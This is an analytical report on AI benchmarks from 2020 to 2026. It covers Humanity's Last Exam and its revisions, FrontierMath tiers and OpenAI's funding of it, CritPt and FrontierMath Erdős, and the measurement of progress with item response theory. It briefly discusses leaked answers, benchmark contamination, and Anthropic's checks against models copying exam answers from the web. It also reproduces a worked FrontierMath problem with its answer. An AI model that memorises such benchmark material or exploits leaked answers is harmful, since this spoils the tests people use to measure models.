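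HLE has no human baseline, unlike MMLU and GPQA, which have rough ones. A claim that a model has reached "human level" on HLE therefore can't be checked against a human score.

### From 3,000 questions to HLE-Diamond

HLE has changed several times since its release, and scores on different versions are not directly comparable.

| Version | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First release | January 2025 | 3,000 questions |
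| HLE-preview | Early 2025 | 2,700 questions |
| HLE | April 2025 | 2,500 questions, after the removal of reported errors and searchable questions |
| HLE-Rolling | Latest version September 2026 | A continually corrected version, with harder questions in place of some easy ones |
| HLE-Diamond | In use by October 2026 | 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge |

Phan and colleagues released the first version in January 2025. A month later, Scale AI announced a bug bounty, which paid members of the public for finding significant errors, especially subtle ones. The organizers checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where necessary. The bounty ended on March 21, 2025. Scale Labs used the intermediate version, which had 2,700 questions, for a leaderboard that it now keeps only as a legacy page.

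The makers also looked for questions that a model could answer by searching the web. They tested search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Sonar models from the AI search company Perplexity, on the questions with and without search tools. If a model got a question right only with search, a person checked whether the answer was easy to find online and removed the question if it was. Better search models might find answers that these early ones missed. Scores hardly changed after the removals, which suggests that easily searchable questions had not been raising the scores of models tested without search.

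On April 3, 2025, the makers fixed the exam at 2,500 questions, including some from a backup pool. This is the version that the *Nature* article describes and that most people mean by HLE. The makers also accepted thousands of late submissions and used them to build a second private set.

The *Nature* article, published in January 2026, announced plans for HLE-Rolling, a separate version that would change in response to feedback and give researchers something to move to when models reach the noise ceiling of the original. According to Scale Labs, by September 2026 the makers had spent a year cleaning up the benchmark with internal checks and outside experts. In the September 17 version, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their held-out set.

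Replacing easy questions lowers scores for the same reason the original filter did. Suppose a model scores 50% on 2,500 questions, and the makers replace 250 that it always gets right with 250 that it gets right 20% of the time. The model loses 200 correct answers, and its score drops to 42%. Anyone comparing the two scores without knowing about the change would think the model had become worse. The replacement questions also stop being private once they are in a public exam.

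HLE-Diamond is a smaller version of the exam, with 1,000 questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, a combined measure of model ability. It describes HLE-Diamond as a "refined" version from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, but its announcement does not explain how the makers chose the questions. The name recalls GPQA Diamond, which kept questions that experts tended to answer correctly and non-experts tended to miss. The announcement does not indicate that HLE-Diamond used a similar rule, and HLE never had the repeated expert and non-expert answers that such a rule needs.

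The scores depend partly on how the questions were selected. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in the announcement, 68%. Removing questions with wrong keys would tend to raise a strong model's score, while removing easy questions would lower it, and readers can't tell how many of each were removed. The even split between reasoning and knowledge questions also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half, so it would have scored 70% overall if 60% of the questions had tested reasoning. The smaller exam is also less precise, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points at a score of 68%, compared with 1.8 points for 2,500 questions. Outside researchers have produced another cleaned version, HLE-Verified.

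### How final the "last exam" was meant to be

The abstract of the January 2025 preprint presented HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The corresponding sentence in *Nature* replaces "final" with "expert-level". The *Nature* article uses the abbreviation HLE almost throughout and mentions "Humanity's Last Exam" as the original name.

Even at first, Phan and colleagues claimed less for HLE than its name suggests, calling it "far from the last benchmark" for AI. They did not expect it to stay hard for long, and thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025, more than six times o1's score at launch. They reasoned that once a model did well on HLE, testers would learn little from giving it more short academic questions with known answers, and should turn to other kinds of work. The *Nature* article expresses the hope that HLE will speed up the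 move to more dynamic and open-ended tests.

HLE's makers caution that a high score would not by itself show an ability to do research. It would not by itself show artificial general intelligence either, because HLE consists of structured problems and does not test open-ended research or creative problem-solving. Artificial Analysis now gives HLE-Diamond 10% of the weight in its index and gives much more to coding, office work and scientific tasks that models carry out with tools.

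## FrontierMath and CritPt: research-level problems with checkable answers

In November 2024, about two months before the first release of Humanity's Last Exam, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, credit more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). None of the six leading models tested, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, solved more than 2% of the problems, even though they could run Python code as they worked.

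Mathematical research mostly produces proofs, which experts have to grade. FrontierMath therefore uses problems in which the hard work leads to a number or another exact object that a program can compare with the answer key.

### From a theorem to a 25-digit number

One example in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* is to find a polynomial p of degree 19, meaning its highest power is x¹⁹, for which the curve given by p(x) = p(y) has at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. One piece is always the line x = y, because equal inputs give equal outputs. For a typical polynomial, the rest of the curve is a single piece that doesn't break up any further.

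Apart from shifting and rescaling, the only solution is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 19. Suitably scaled, it turns 2 cos θ into 2 cos 19θ. Two angles a and b give the same result exactly when a equals b or −b, shifted by a whole number of nineteenths of a full turn. A shift of zero gives the line x = y. The other 18 shifts form nine pairs, because shifting forwards or backwards by the same amount gives the same ellipse. The curve therefore has ten pieces, one line and nine ellipses.

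This is still a family of polynomials, which would be hard to mark by program. The problem therefore adds conditions that only one member meets: p must be odd, so that p(−x) = −p(x), and have real coefficients, with 1 in front of x¹⁹ and −19 in front of x. The test-taker then reports p(19), which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179, a number nobody will guess by luck. In another public problem, the result is the proportion of prime numbers with a certain property, and the test-taker gives its first seven decimal places as a whole number.

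Besiroglu and colleagues required that the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics be less than 1%, and reviewers looked for shortcuts. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, so grading doesn't need a judge model to check whether two expressions match.

### The tiers and the error rate

FrontierMath eventually grew to 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch published twelve problems as examples and reports scores on the rest.

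Epoch AI added Tier 4 after its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing problems. Scientific American reports that writers earned $7,500 for each new problem that o4-mini failed to solve. To finish the set, Epoch brought several dozen mathematicians together for two days and asked each to prepare a problem that tested a technique from their own research.

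Expert reviewers checked every problem in the original set for correctness and ambiguity. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review of the set as it then stood had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on June 12, together 42% of the 350.

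It isn't clear why human reviewers missed so many errors. When a problem takes days to solve, a reviewer probably follows the author's solution instead of starting afresh, and so may repeat its mistakes. Readers were also slow to report a nonsensical formula in the first public example. Apparently no one did so for about four months, according to the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

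### OpenAI's funding and access

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score that Fortune (2025) put at "a shade over 25%". The best earlier models had scored less than 2%. The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, was the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

Another LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians had not known about this. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email each other about the problems. According to the post, most of them probably expected the questions and answers to stay fully private.

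Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access.

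Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them. In a reply to the LessWrong post, Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have refused any agreement that hid OpenAI's role from contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

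Several commenters found this promise too narrow. A developer that holds the problems and answers can test many small experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on any of the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Glazer believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, notes that this matched a lower figure OpenAI had also given in December.

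In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model or more computing power than it did. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. The released o3 differed slightly from the announced model because OpenAI had tuned it for speed.

Memorization does not seem to explain the gap. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so a model that had memorized them during training would presumably have retained them at release and scored well.

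A later model allows a more direct check. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The results don't rule out a modest advantage from having the solutions, because with only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 15 points.

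### How Tier 4 became saturated

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best score when Tier 4 came out in July 2025 was 6.3%, which is three of the 48 private problems. That score came from o4-mini, the model that the problem writers had earned money for defeating. GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems (13%), Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%.

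All these scores come from the original version, in which 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems later needed correction or removal. If all of those errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, the highest attainable score would have been about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been roughly three-fifths of that. The real maximum was probably higher, since some errors may have been harmless. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts, reports that the revision raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

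In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier, missing one of 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%, and OpenAI describes the tier as saturated. Correcting the problems can account for only part of the rise. Even if the earlier score is measured against a ceiling of 62%, the best score rose from about 10% to 98% in fourteen months.

### CritPt, the physics counterpart

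CritPt, short for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking - Physics Test", applies a similar approach to physics. Epoch AI describes it as the work of more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions, led by Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. The physicists modeled its 71 unpublished challenges on projects a beginning researcher might take on, and divided them into about 190 smaller tasks called checkpoints.

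In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.7% on CritPt by itself. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) used software that splits a problem into parts and gives each to a separate agent, and raised the score to 31.4%, then the highest on the leaderboard.

The second version has 70 questions. Artificial Analysis gave them to seven frontier models, five times each, and dropped the 30 questions that all seven solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra leads on the remaining 40 with 72%. A model that solved all 30 of the dropped questions and 72% of the rest would score 84% on the full set, so leading models score lower on the hard subset than they would on all 70 questions.

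All seven models got full marks on those 30 questions, so dropping the questions keeps the models in the same order but widens the gaps between them. A 4-point lead on 70 questions becomes a 7-point lead on 40. With only 40 questions, the margin of error on a score of 72% is about 14 points, so GPT-6 Astra's 11-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could be due to chance.

### What a right answer shows about the reasoning

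Most of the published solution to the polynomial problem proves that no other kind of polynomial works, but a test-taker can skip that proof. Someone who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials split the curve in this way can check the conditions, calculate p(19) and get full marks. That takes real knowledge, but much less than proving the theorem. Conversely, a sound argument with one arithmetic error gets no marks.

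*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, argues more broadly for caution about the benchmark's scores. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool. But when the writer, a former IMO silver medalist, tried the model on a Hungarian high-school competition that requires proofs, it did worse than he had in ninth grade. He suspected that many problems with numerical answers can be solved with a familiar method and careful calculation. He had helped select such problems for competitions and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative.

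His comparison was not quite fair, because he used the ordinary chat version of the model. Glazer, who had read the reasoning behind the high score, replied that OpenAI had given the model far more time and that it was fairly good at catching its own errors. In Epoch's test, under less generous conditions, the model scored 11%.

In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Epoch also asked mathematicians to read the model's reasoning. They rated its ability to bring in relevant mathematical results at 3 out of 5 or better on about 66% of the problems. But most found its style informal, and one called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner". Current models are much better at proofs, so these findings no longer reflect what AI can do. They still show that a model can answer FrontierMath problems correctly without being able to prove its answers.

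The First Proof project tests proofs directly. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published, and the AI systems write ordinary proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that in the second round, thirty referees graded 39 submissions from four systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Referees could also judge a proof's novelty and ask for revisions, which is impossible with an answer key. But experts must repeat all this work for every new system.

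### Problems without an answer key

In January 2026, Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for the set, a program can check a proposed solution even though nobody has one yet. It may be very hard to find a graph with certain properties, for instance, but easy to confirm that a given graph has them.

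This restricts the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the set favors questions about constructing objects or algorithms, that it leaves out many important questions, and that AI may be especially good at the kind it includes. Some checks provide strong numerical evidence rather than proof. Some problems may also ask for an object that doesn't exist. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable, so the highest attainable score is unknown, and a model may fail a problem simply because the problem has no solution.

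The first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had rated it only "moderately interesting", but Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* notes that he planned to write up the solution for publication.

FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, avoids several of these difficulties. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 still-open problems that he considered important and hard. A model solves a problem by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of the proof.

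However, the model must also translate its argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A low score may therefore understate a model's mathematical ability.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Both solutions were results that no mathematician had found, so a score of 3% is a greater achievement here than on an ordinary exam. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

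By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training. Epoch can correct for this by comparing models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

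## How scores rose from 2020 to 2026, and what produced the rise

When Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in September 2020, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 43.9% of its questions correctly. By late 2026 the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, 96% on GPQA Diamond and, with tools, 74% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

The table below shows scores on the three exams since their launch. Scores with tools have their own column because the exams are easier for a model that can look things up. Most of the 2026 figures for HLE come from developers' tests of their own models. R&D World (2026) collected several of them from launch documents, and Vellum, an AI software company, repeats Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

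| Exam | Date | Model | No tools | With tools | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | – | Hendrycks and colleagues; five worked examples |
| MMLU | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | – | OpenAI; five worked examples |
| MMLU | Mid-2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% | – | OpenAI; reasoning written out |
| MMLU | By January 2026 | Leading models | Over 90% | – | Various testers and prompts |
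| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | – | Rein and colleagues; worked examples, reasoning written out |
| GPQA Diamond | September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | – | OpenAI; pass@1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | – | Artificial Analysis; no worked examples |
| HLE | Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – | The exam's makers; all 2,500 questions |
| HLE | February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | – | 26.6% | OpenAI; an agent that searches the web |
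| HLE | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – | The exam's makers; all 2,500 questions |
| HLE | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | – | Google; extended reasoning |
| HLE | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Anthropic; tools were web search and code |
| HLE | By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | OpenAI; developer's own setup |
| HLE | By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | Anthropic; developer's own setup |
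| HLE | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | Anthropic; developer's own setup |
| HLE | By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | Anthropic; developer's own setup |
| HLE | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | – | Artificial Analysis; text-only questions, maximum effort |
| HLE | Autumn 2026 | Top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard | 54.8% | – | Scale Labs; all 2,500 questions |
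| HLE | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% | Anthropic; developer's own setup |

### What the table shows

MMLU scores rose by more than 42 points in the two and a half years to March 2023 and by only a few points afterwards. GPQA Diamond remained useful for a little longer. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its Intelligence Index on September 4, 2026, less than three years after the benchmark's release, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated".

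HLE scores rose almost as fast as Phan and colleagues had thought plausible when they forecast more than 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best score by February 12, 2026, was 48.4%, which Gemini 3 Deep Think achieved without tools. The forecast was therefore slightly too optimistic for models without tools, and Claude Mythos Preview passed 50% without them in April. The forecast didn't specify whether tools counted. They might have lifted Gemini 3 Deep Think above 50%, since they typically added 4 to 11 points to a model's score in 2026.

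Live Science also reports that human experts score around 90% in their own domains, although HLE has no human baseline. Sources differ slightly on the starting score. Live Science gives o1's score at launch as 8.3% and Fortune (2025) as roughly 9%, while the *Nature* article gives 8.0% on the finished exam, which had fewer questions.

Anthropic reports 60.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, and the figure in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* is 59.1%. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the difference matters little.

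Refusals can affect scores more. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the model refused 9% of HLE's questions in independent testing and scored 53%. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, it got about 58% of the other questions right, close to the 57.8% Anthropic reported. Artificial Analysis (2026) instead has the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer the blocked questions, so the resulting scores partly reflect the older model's performance. This happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index.

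### Why equal gains in points are not equal gains in ability

A ten-point gain eliminates a larger share of a model's errors when the starting score is higher. A rise from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth of the errors, while a rise from 86% to 96% eliminates more than two-thirds.

Odds show this difference. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, or p / (1 − p) for a score of p. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, while going from 86% to 96% roughly quadruples them, from about 6 to 24.

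On HLE, o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the makers' own tests, and the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard has 54.8%. The second gain (29.5 points) is much larger than the first (17.3 points), but the odds of a correct answer rose by similar factors, from 0.09 to 0.34 (3.9 times) and then to 1.21 (3.6 times). The first gain is probably overstated, because the filter had lowered o1's score.

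Odds can mislead on multiple-choice exams unless we first correct for guessing. On GPQA Diamond, the raw odds of a correct answer rose about 5-fold from GPT-4 (39%) to o1 (77.3%), and nearly 8-fold from o1 to GPT-6 Astra (96.3%). After correcting for guessing, the increases are about 10-fold and 8-fold, so the earlier one was slightly larger.

Odds are also unstable near the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% on 198 questions means it missed about seven. If four of those seven had wrong answer keys, its true odds would be more than twice the measured odds.

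### A common scale for different exams

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to whole benchmarks. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results come in. The formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

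score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(odds) = α(C − D)

so a given gain in capability always multiplies the odds on a benchmark by the same factor.

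This example combines the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated for three OpenAI models with two invented exams. Both exams have a slope of 4, and their difficulties are 2 and 3.

| Model | Capability | Score on easier exam | Score on harder exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 28% | 0.7% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |

For GPT-5 on the harder exam, C − D is −0.35 and α(C − D) is −1.4, which gives 1 / (1 + e^1.4), or 20%.

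Capability rose by 0.51 in the first step and 0.37 in the second. Over the same two steps, scores on the easier exam rose by 47 points and then 18, which might suggest that progress was slowing. Scores on the harder exam rose by about 5 points and then 14, which looks like an acceleration.

The formula can also be used to compare models that took different exams. Suppose a later model takes only the harder exam and scores 50%. Its capability must be 3, so it would score 98% on the easier exam. This requires scores from other models that took both exams, because those scores are needed to work out how much harder one exam is than the other.

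Ho and colleagues applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. The index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across effort settings and providers, so it measures what a model can do under favorable conditions rather than what an ordinary user gets.

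### What the scale shows about the pace of progress

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The result did not depend much on the choice of benchmarks. When they dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the analysis 100 times, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

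To give the units a practical meaning, they compared capability with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The two measures are closely related, and by their conversion 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, or a doubling roughly every four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch's index can combine many benchmarks, but its numbers are harder to interpret than time horizons.

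Progress may have sped up in 2024. In the best fit to the data, the rate rises in April of that year from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. That is 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold increase that Ho and colleagues had chosen as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. In simulations with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. The time horizon data show a similar change in 2024, which makes a real acceleration more likely, although the two measures cover many of the same models.

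The scale also has weaknesses. Its formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing keeps multiple-choice scores above 0% and errors in answer keys keep top scores below 100%. The scale probably overestimates the difficulty of new exams on which no model yet does well, because all their scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice.

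A single number also hides specialization. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. But the simplification is reasonable, because benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which built a similar scale from other data, compared how ten benchmarks ranked models and found a typical correlation of 0.81 between two rankings, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

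Composite indices that simply average scores are easier to understand, but the tests in them change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The company had replaced several tests with harder ones in between, so the similar scores don't mean that progress stopped. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale.

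*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) addresses the same problem by treating a benchmark as new when a revision changes more than half of the models' scores and the typical change is at least one point. A similar rule would also separate scores on the original HLE from those on HLE-Diamond.

### Larger training runs and better methods

A model's capability depends partly on its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The effect is hard to isolate because developers usually improve their methods while increasing compute. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four models of different sizes, trained with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation should come mainly from compute.

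On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units (0.168 × ln 10), or around eight months of progress at the usual pace.

They used this slope to estimate that better methods added about 0.3 units a year at a fixed level of compute, slightly more than half of the frontier's total progress. At that rate, developers needed only about one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If the remaining 0.25 units came from larger training runs, compute must have grown about 4.5-fold a year.

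How much of the progress came from methods is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave different slopes, and methods could plausibly have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or from a fifth of the progress to nearly all of it. A larger training run also does not guarantee a better model. GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

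### Training models to reason

The biggest change in methods was probably the training of reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Earlier models learned mainly by predicting text and could write out their reasoning if asked. Developers train reasoning models on many problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. The models learn to reason at length, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail.

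Capability estimates for OpenAI's models suggest that this reasoning training had a large effect. GPT-4o scored 1.77. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with much more compute but without reasoning training, scored 2.09. o1 scored 2.28, and even the small o1-mini beat GPT-4.5, with 2.16. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast based on the trend up to September 2024 would have been slightly too low.

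The comparison may exaggerate the general benefit, because the benchmarks in the data lean towards mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, the kind the models were trained on. The timing also doesn't fit perfectly, since the estimated acceleration began in April 2024, five months before o1. That date is imprecise, though, because the data include so few frontier models.

Developers might also have raised scores by tuning models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published scores with benchmarks they had ignored. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is about a fifth of a year's progress and could easily be due to chance. So targeting well-known benchmarks doesn't seem to explain much of the rise, though a test with 19 benchmarks could miss a moderate effect, and contamination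 has to be tested separately.

### More reasoning per question

Most frontier models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Comparing one model's scores at different settings isolates the effect of extra reasoning, because the model itself stays the same.

Higher effort settings raise scores substantially over a broad set of tasks. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort on the October version of its Intelligence Index. The maximum setting cost about ten times as much, $10.04 per task instead of $0.98. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29 points between its lowest and highest settings. But much of the index consists of long agentic tasks, where effort probably matters more than on an exam with short answers.

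Near the top of the range, raising a model's effort setting barely changes its HLE score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.7% at its second-highest setting and 59.1% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* found that accuracy on HLE rose with the number of output tokens, the word fragments a model writes, up to about 16,000 and then fell. The fall may reflect harder questions rather than harm from the extra reasoning, because models tend to write most on the questions they find hardest. The finding also comes from 2025 models, and later ones may make better use of long reasoning.

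The leading models use a lot of computation to answer test questions. Claude Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, almost four times as many as the median model, according to Artificial Analysis. A record score can therefore reflect both a better model and more spending on computation.

### Tools

OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour, scored 26.6% on HLE in February 2025, almost three times the previous best score, set by o1. But deep research ran on o3, a newer model, so the jump combines the effects of the tools and the newer model. Six months later, GPT-5 scored nearly as high without tools.

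Comparing each model's scores with and without tools gives a better estimate of how much tools help. In R&D World's table, tools raise the score by 10.8 points for GPT-5.5, 8.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, 7.9 for Claude Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Claude Mythos 5. In the figures Vellum repeats, Claude Fable 5.1 gains only 4.1 points.

Tools thus added less for the models that already did better without them. The same pattern appears in the odds of a correct answer, which tools multiplied by 1.55 for GPT-5.5 and by 1.19 for Claude Fable 5.1, so higher starting scores don't fully explain the smaller gains. Perhaps the stronger models already knew more of what a search would find, or could do more of the calculations without running code.

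A "with tools" score can also reflect features of the test other than tools. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary of Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model could search the web, open pages and run code. The software also condensed the model's working notes every 50,000 tokens, which let it continue for up to 3 million tokens. Some of the 7.9-point gain may therefore come from the longer working time. To limit cheating, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had a second Claude model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the second model confirmed that the answer came from a source about HLE.

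Five Claude models, from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1, scored between 63.6% and 65.0% with tools. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 74.2%, which showed that 65% was not the highest attainable score. Wrong answer keys had been an obvious possible cause of such a limit. The 9-point jump is too large to be chance, and could come from a stronger model, better use of search, or answers that had leaked onto the web.

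### Reasoning questions and knowledge questions

The two halves of HLE-Diamond allow a comparison between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows models one attempt at each question and no tools.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Claude scored 58% on the knowledge questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Claude's overall lead of 4 points (68% to 64%) therefore comes entirely from the knowledge questions. With 500 questions in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the models is about 6 points, so the 8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

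Nobody has shown that the two halves are equally hard, so the scores don't establish that models are better at reasoning than at recalling facts. Choosing more obscure facts or harder puzzles would lower the corresponding score.

Still, the pattern fits the causes of the rise. Training models to reason and letting them reason for longer help most on questions they can work out from what they know, and less on questions that depend on a fact they never learned, such as the reading of a rare inscription. A web search could supply some of those facts, so tools would probably narrow the gap between the two halves.

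## Audits of the answer keys

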